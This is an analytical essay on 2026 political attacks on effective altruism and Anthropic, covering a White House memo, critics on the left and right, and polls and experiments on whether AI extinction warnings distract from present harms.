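Coxon's warning could be true even if his resignation was carefully planned. Help from a publicist can explain why he was on television, but not why Hubinger, whose job is to know about these risks, said he was right.

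### The memo about Amodei

In the last full week of September, a memo about effective altruism began circulating inside the White House. Axios obtained a copy and reported that a political adviser to Trump who does not work for the White House wrote it with Trump in mind (Curi and Caputo, 2026, *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"*).

The memo says that effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline". It accuses the movement of putting "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families, future hypothetical people over the living" and possible machine minds ahead of Americans. It names Dario and Daniela Amodei among the people who built the movement's network, and calls Anthropic's connections to it "the Anthropic knot".

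Some of those connections are close, since Daniela Amodei's husband, Holden Karnofsky, co-founded GiveWell and used to run Open Philanthropy. But the memo wrongly puts Dario Amodei at the foundation of effective altruism. Karnofsky, Ord and MacAskill have much better claims to have founded it. According to Curi and Caputo, Trump's allies chose Amodei partly because his politics and focus on safety made him an easy target. A senior official told them that Anthropic staff had asked months earlier whether Amodei could meet Trump, and that the White House discouraged this because Trump would find him "a little too weird".

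The list of priorities is distorted, but each item has some basis in fact. Effective altruists generally think a foreigner's life matters as much as a citizen's, not more. They send money abroad because it saves more lives there. Some also want to reduce the suffering of farmed shrimp, which doesn't require caring less about families. The claim about hypothetical people is more accurate, at least for strong longtermists.

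Other parts of the memo have even less to do with Anthropic. It mentions abortion, veganism and civil rights for digital minds without directly tying any of them to Amodei, and mentions Bankman-Fried without connecting him to these issues. Forlini notes that the movement was still easy for conservatives to caricature, because 70% of effective altruists in a 2024 survey placed themselves on the left and some members have argued for open borders.

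The attack came as Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors had reason to worry that the company would remain a target. Trump supporters were not the only critics. A Democratic donor who had invested in an AI company told Axios that effective altruists' beliefs were "crazy" and dangerous, and that what they said about AI safety was "bullshit".

### How the messages spread

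In *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign*, Gold (2026) reported on 17 September that the administration was casting effective altruists as the enemy. The memo cannot have started this campaign, because it appeared about a week after the Pentagon's slogan and Sankar's essay. It seems to be an attempt to gather existing complaints and aim them at Amodei. The memo's references to shrimp, foreigners and future generations had already appeared in Sankar's essay, but this doesn't show that they were copied from him, since people have for years made fun of effective altruists for caring about shrimp.

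The messages spread through official accounts, sympathetic media and ordinary supporters. Michael's office posted on X, and he gave interviews to Fox News. A user of Free Republic, a conservative forum, shared an excerpt from Sankar's essay the day it came out, and another shared the Pirate Wires post within a day of its publication.

Later that day, *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped* (Smith, 2026), an article on the conservative site RedState, repeated the story about the public relations firm. Townhall Media owns both RedState and the site that had questioned Coxon's story two weeks earlier. A reader who saw both articles might have thought that two independent outlets had reached the same conclusion.

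This side clearly coordinated to some extent too, since a Trump adviser had written talking points for the White House. But Sankar, Sacks and Goertzel had their own reasons to dislike effective altruism and needed no instructions. The same is probably true of most people who shared Coxon's thread.

### The replies

Anthropic had been distancing itself from effective altruism for some time. Daniela Amodei told *Wired* in 2025, "I don't identify with that terminology." Amanda Askell, a philosopher who helps write the document that sets out how Anthropic's AI should behave, said effective altruism was "not a theme of the organization". Dario Amodei has also said he is not a member of the movement, and has promoted AI's benefits as well as warned of its dangers.

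These denials address whether Anthropic's leaders belong to the movement, but not the movement's influence on the company through early staff and funders. Anthropic is also preparing to sell shares, so it has an obvious reason to play down an unpopular connection. The company would have been more convincing if it had said which of the movement's ideas it still accepts and which it rejects.

Peter Singer openly defended the movement in *The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it* (20 October 2026). He wrote that the Pentagon's slogan revealed more about the Pentagon than about effective altruism. He contrasted the administration's cuts to foreign aid with the $1.4 billion that donors had given through GiveWell to charities that should save more than 340,000 lives. That is about $4,100 a life, close to the figure that Greaves and MacAskill use for bednets.

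Singer's reply is a good answer to anyone who thinks effective altruists care only about shrimp and robots. It does less to answer Sankar, who was mainly worried about the movement's influence over AI, because someone can admire GiveWell and still think its supporters have too much power in Washington.

### The left's version and the government's

The officials' attacks resemble those from the left in several ways. The memo portrays effective altruism as a fringe, cultish group, and Maréchal writes of a "cult of AI". The complaint that effective altruism puts hypothetical future people above the living is the same charge about utopia that Torres made in 2021. Sacks and Sankar describe a network of billionaires behind AI safety, much as Gebru and Torres do. Both sides also dislike the idea that digital minds might one day matter as much as people.

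But the government and critics on the left disagree about whom the movement serves. The government says effective altruists are trying to hold back American technology companies. Gyauch-Lewis (2026) argues nearly the opposite in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, published in The New Republic, claiming that Silicon Valley's elite embraced the movement because it justified the oligarchy they wanted to build. The government's account is hard to reconcile with the fact that so many effective altruists work at the leading AI companies, and the left's with the fact that some of Silicon Valley's richest investors want to destroy the movement.

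The memo and Torres also disagree about foreigners. The memo objects that effective altruists care too much about people in other countries, whereas Torres, citing Beckstead's passage on saving lives in rich countries, accused longtermists of caring too little about people in poor ones. Most of the movement's global health money goes to poor countries, which supports the memo's description more than Torres's, although many people would think that spending is good.

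The largest difference is over policy. Trump and Sacks want as little regulation of AI as possible, while Gebru and her colleagues want governments to make companies disclose their data and answer for the harm their products do. Greenwood (2026), in *Why We Can't Let Enormous Weirdos Regulate AI*, is as rude about AI safety researchers as any official, comparing them to people who win vast sums to study whether superintelligent dogs will grow thumbs and attack humanity with drones. But Greenwood argues that governments made drones safer through a long, boring process run by aviation experts, and that AI needs something similar. The Pentagon's slogan contains no such proposal, and Michael would leave the market to deal with the harms.

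A reader who dislikes effective altruism could therefore agree with both campaigns about the movement but would still have to choose between their policies. AI safety advocates and left-wing critics would often make the same choice, since both want companies to disclose more.

The eugenics charge comes almost entirely from the left. It does not appear in the quoted statements by Hegseth, Trump, Michael and Sacks, in the Pentagon's slogan, or in Axios's account of the memo. The memo mentions abortion, but nothing Axios reports from it concerns heredity. Officials may have thought that talking about shrimp would work better with their voters. The eugenics charge would also have been awkward for them, because some of the administration's Silicon Valley allies are enthusiastic about embryo screening.

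Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics* accuses Yudkowsky and Soares of eugenics. It argues that they want to build superintelligent AI as quickly as possible and merely think humanity isn't ready yet. That is hard to reconcile with Yudkowsky's call for an indefinite worldwide ban. Trump's officials would object to the ban far more than to anything he has written about genes.

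## What effect have the accusations had?

In the most recent polling, from early 2025, almost no Americans could explain what effective altruism is, so very few can have had a view on whether it is eugenic. There are signs of damage inside the movement, but the collapse of FTX explains them at least as well as the accusations do. Nobody seems to have published a study of how any of the three accusations affected the public or government. Researchers have experimentally tested one of the critics' claims, that warnings about extinction distract people from AI's present harms, and found little support for it.

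### Who has heard of effective altruism?

The best figures on public awareness of effective altruism come from Rethink Priorities, a research group with close ties to the movement. It surveyed about 5,600 US adults between February and April 2025 and weighted the answers to match the population by age, income, party and several other traits. About effective altruism, 12% of adults said they had heard of it, but 8% said they had heard of "Globally Neutral Advocacy", which the researchers had made up. The estimate for effective altruism fell to 1–2% when people who said they understood it were asked to explain it in their own words.

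Longtermism was less well known. Only 5% claimed to know the word, fewer than claimed to know the invented word. About as many people recognised MacAskill or Bostrom as recognised a fake name on the list, while 20% had heard of Bankman-Fried.

Press coverage of TESCREAL does not seem to have made the American public much more aware of effective altruism (EA). *Are 1 in 5 Americans familiar with EA?* reports a survey from October 2023, a few months after newspapers picked up the acronym. It estimated that 1% or 3% of people really knew of EA, depending on how strictly the researchers judged their answers, and found no dramatic rise since May 2022.

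The few people who know the movement mostly like it. In 2025, 65–70% of them had a positive view and 20–28% a negative one. In the previous wave, *Pulse 2024*, 51% of those who passed the strictest test of knowledge had a positive view and 38% a negative one. Rethink Priorities found no reliable difference between the two years, and only about fifty of the 4,890 respondents in 2024 passed that test, so the figures are weak evidence of a recovery.

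People who had heard of FTX rated effective altruism lower than people who hadn't. Among those who passed the strictest test, the average ratings were 4.4 and 5.6. The scandal is the obvious explanation, but people who followed the FTX story probably read more news in general and may have come across the other criticisms too.

Rethink Priorities also showed a short description of the movement to people who had never heard of it. Of these, 57% responded positively, 36% were neutral and 7% responded negatively. The description was accurate but friendly. It said that effective altruists use "reasoning and evidence" to find the best ways of doing good, gave comparing charities as its example, and listed global poverty, factory farming and risks to the long-term future as causes. It didn't mention billionaires or digital minds. The result therefore shows that people like the idea of charities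 that work, but it is very little evidence of how they would react to Torres's description or Sankar's. Showing different descriptions to random halves of a sample would be easy, but nobody seems to have done it.

Approval of the description had slipped from 64% in 2024, with the largest drops among Republicans, older people and those with less education. In 2025, 67% of Democrats and 50% of Republicans approved of it. Attacks by Trump's officials probably don't explain the decline, because these respondents had never heard of the movement. Sacks was already denouncing it in 2025, but Hegseth and the Pentagon did not join in until 2026.

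All these surveys also predate September 2026, when the president's allies made effective altruism a national news story. Awareness has probably risen since then, though I doubt most people could explain in their own words what effective altruism is.

### The polls of September 2026

People in this dispute quote Politico's poll more often than any other. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that the London firm Public First surveyed 2,064 US adults online from 13 to 15 September. Of these, 17% thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% called the risk "significant" and 26% called it moderate, a total of 63%. The margin of error was 2.2 percentage points.

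Forlini cites this figure as a sign that anti-AI sentiment "seems to have *grown*" since the administration began its campaign against effective altruism. The poll can't show that, because Public First was already interviewing people when Sankar's essay, Trump's call to Huang and the first attacks of that week came on or around 14 September. Many respondents must have answered before they could have heard about any of these events.

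A later poll would not have settled the matter either, because showing that concern grew requires an earlier poll with the same question and the same kind of sample. The nearest earlier poll differs in both. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports that 27% of 3,008 registered voters thought in late May and early June that AI was likely to cause human extinction. "Likely" is a much stronger claim than "at least a moderate risk", the wording behind the 63% figure, so the difference in wording alone may explain the gap.

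Even with identical questions, the polls could not isolate the campaign's effect, because other events may also have changed opinion. Coxon had resigned on 8 September, and Altman, Musk and Hassabis had called for slower development. Those events could have raised concern by more than the campaign lowered it, so the polls could have gone up even if the campaign worked. Measuring its effect would require comparing people who saw its messages with similar people who did not, ideally by deciding at random who saw them, and no such study has appeared.

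The polls do show how far the administration was from public opinion when it began. Trump called fear of AI a hoax, but 60% of his 2024 voters and 70% of Kamala Harris's saw at least a moderate risk. Among his voters, 44% wanted to pause development because AI is already "good enough", as did 58% of hers. The wording of the question matters here as well. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

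Politico's poll also measured support for one of the accusations. About half of respondents thought that AI leaders who warn of human extinction believe what they say, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing. The question was about industry leaders, so it doesn't show what people think of researchers or activists who don't sell AI products.

Worry about AI has become more partisan since 2023. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. A separate YouGov poll on 18–21 September, reported in *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), found that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans considered AI's risks very serious. Republican politicians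 may have kept conservatives' worries down, or liberals may have grown more worried because they distrust the technology executives who work with Trump. The 2023 and 2026 figures are consistent with both explanations.

A high poll number also does not mean that people care very much. In Jain's poll, only 6% of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought AI was likely to end humanity but did not name it.

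### Do warnings of extinction distract people from present harms?

As part of the utopia charge, critics say that talk of a future catastrophe distracts from biased software, job losses and misinformation. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi 2025, *PNAS*) tested a version of this claim in three experiments. Hoes and Gilardi registered their hypotheses in advance, so they could not choose them to fit the data.

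The experiments took place online between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans. Hoes and Gilardi split the participants into four groups. Three groups each read five news headlines with their opening lines. One group read about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another about its immediate harms, and the third about its benefits. The fourth group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten the headlines from real ones in the style of the *New York Times*, to keep the writing quality similar across groups.

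Participants then rated what AI is capable of causing, how likely various outcomes are within ten years, and how large the impact would be. The table gives the main effects of reading about existential risk, compared with reading nothing. The adjusted *p*-value allows for the 69 hypotheses tested, since a few would probably have passed the usual 0.05 threshold by luck without the adjustment.

| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted *p* |
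|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | under 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Impact of immediate harms | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
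| | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

The headlines about extinction made people take extinction more seriously. If they had also distracted people from immediate harms, the ratings of those harms should have fallen. Only the rating of impact in the second experiment fell, and the drop narrowly missed statistical significance. Critics could reasonably cite that result, though it did not appear in the larger third experiment. In every group, people thought AI was both more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones and more likely to do so.

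So a few alarming headlines do not seem to make people less concerned about present harms. This does not answer most of the critics' argument, because Gebru and her colleagues are mainly concerned with institutions. A participant can rate both kinds of risk highly without choosing between them, but a parliamentary committee has limited hearings and a foundation has a limited budget. The experiments also measured reactions to a single set of headlines, not to years of coverage.

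*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction. It treats the result as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It contrasts the experiments with work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

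*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) argues that it would take several steps to show that talk of extinction has distracted institutions from present harms. Critics often say that such talk brought hype and investment to AI, but a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT brought the investment, which then made people worry about extinction. Even if the talk did attract money, critics would still have to show that the money came at the expense of work on present harms. The paper accepts that some distraction is possible when people discuss only imaginary future systems and explicitly play down current problems, or when technology executives resist regulation while promoting self-regulation.

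Budgets and hearing schedules might show whether the distraction has happened. *Attention on existential risk from AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that it probably hasn't, but the forum's readers are hardly neutral, and no independent study has tracked funding and officials' time.

### The movement after FTX

Effective altruists have surveyed themselves often, and the surveys show some of what changed after 2022. But it is hard to separate the effects of the FTX collapse, the racism scandals and the TESCREAL acronym, because all three came between November 2022 and March 2023.

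The earliest survey comes closest to isolating the effect of FTX's collapse, because it was conducted in December 2022, before the racism scandals. Around half of respondents said the crisis had given them concerns about the movement's leaders, its central organisations or its norms, according to Rethink Priorities' *FTX Community Response Survey Results*. Satisfaction with the community fell slightly.

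Rethink Priorities' *Updates on community health survey results* found that trust in the Centre for Effective Altruism and Open Philanthropy had fallen slightly further since December 2022. Among respondents, 41% agreed that the movement had a "vacuum of leadership", and 46% wanted it to change more in response to FTX than it already had. The racism scandals came between the two surveys and may have contributed to the later decline. But the researchers asked about FTX by name and had no matching question about eugenics, so the data can't separate the effects of the two.

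Responses to effective altruism's main survey fell about 42%, from 3,567 in 2022 to 2,078 in 2024. The movement may have shrunk, but there is no membership list to check this against. Fewer members may have answered the survey, or fewer people may have wanted to call themselves effective altruists.

If criticism from the left had driven people out, left-wing members should have left in greater numbers. *EA Survey 2022* found that 76.6% of respondents leaned left and 2.9% leaned right, and by 2024 the figures were 70% and 4.5%. A drift towards the centre explains this change better than left-wing members leaving. When the survey team looked for individuals who had answered both times, they could not find 77% of the 2022 respondents who had placed themselves on the left, only slightly more than the 73% of the centre-left and 74% of centrists. People on the right were the most likely to be missing,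 though there were few of them to begin with. Of the left-wingers who did answer again, 27% now called themselves centre-left.

Gebru's complaint that the movement is overwhelmingly white and male has also led to little visible change. In 2024, 75% of survey respondents were white and 68.8% were male, a slightly higher share of men than two years earlier.

### Organisations that keep their distance

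Organisations have been more eager than individuals to drop the label. Anthropic is the clearest case. Curi and Caputo describe it as working to distance itself from effective altruism, and quote denials by Daniela Amodei and Amanda Askell. Both spoke in 2025, so they cannot have been responding to the 2026 attacks by Hegseth and the Pentagon's social media account, but Sacks was already criticising the movement in 2025.

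Neither woman gives a reason in her quoted remark, or mentions eugenics or any other accusation. Likelier reasons include Bankman-Fried's conviction, the wish to hire people from outside the movement and, more recently, the planned sale of shares. They may also simply have been telling the truth about themselves.

Open Philanthropy also dropped a name associated with effective altruism when it became Coefficient Giving, though Scribner still described it to readers as "EA-linked". A new name does not change who provides the money or which causes receive it, and the renaming is no evidence that the funder accepted any of the charges.

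Attempts by people to distance themselves from EA have not satisfied the critics. Rao (2026), in *EA Safety*, argues that disputes about membership "rapidly become scholastic" because EA has no formal membership. He instead describes an "EA formation" that runs through philanthropy, rationalism, AI safety and parts of the AI industry, and asks whose thinking it has shaped. On this view, Daniela Amodei could be sincere in distancing herself from EA and still belong to the formation.

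Rao, a blogger, is an unusual critic because he has had friends among the rationalists for nearly twenty years and has mostly kept his disagreements private. He thinks they are good at putting numbers on their uncertainty but bad at doubting the assumptions behind those numbers, such as what counts as valuable and who gets to set priorities. He does not think their aims are malign, but he went public because he thinks their power is still growing "in somewhat alarming ways". If he is right, several years of accusations have done little to reduce that power.

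His approach avoids pointless arguments about labels. Its drawback is that a company has no way to disprove a claim that a movement shaped how its employees think, though it could answer a claim that it belongs to that movement.

### Laws, contracts and research

There is no documented case of the eugenics charge changing a law or stopping a grant. The closest case is the grant that the Future of Life Institute promised to *Nya Dagbladet*'s foundation. The institute says it cancelled the grant before any journalist contacted it. It later tightened its vetting because of the scandal, not because of arguments linking longtermism to Galton's eugenics.

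The distraction argument has spread further in politics. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that Britain's House of Lords called apocalyptic fears about AI exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems. The Lords meant cyber attacks, child abuse material, terrorist content and disinformation, which are rather different from the problems Gebru lists. They also said that catastrophic risks were less likely but that nobody could rule them out. The committee may have reached this position without reading any critic of longtermism, and its advice is not legally binding.

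The charge of authoritarianism has the most powerful supporters, and it accompanied one serious loss, the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic. But the Pentagon would have had the same dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons with a company that had no ties to effective altruism, so the accusation looks more like a justification for the decision than a cause of it.

In mid-September, despite the campaign, Republicans and Democrats in Washington were still debating AI safeguards. Forlini reports a fear that attacks on effective altruism could break up the common ground then forming on AI rules. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published at the end of the month, nevertheless found that 86% of Americans supported independent safety standards for AI companies. It also found that 73% were concerned about a threat to human survival, though they were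 much more worried about people using AI to harm others.

The distraction argument prompted at least one substantial study. Hoes and Gilardi designed their experiments to test it, and their results went against it. The critics they cite include Emily Bender, one of Gebru's co-authors on "Stochastic Parrots", and Alex Hanna, who works at Gebru's institute. The eugenics charge has led to further essays and citations, but no one has shown that it caused a laboratory to drop a project or a funder to change its priorities.

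The most specific reports of lost work come from the critics themselves: Torres and Cremer both say that their criticism cost them collaborators.
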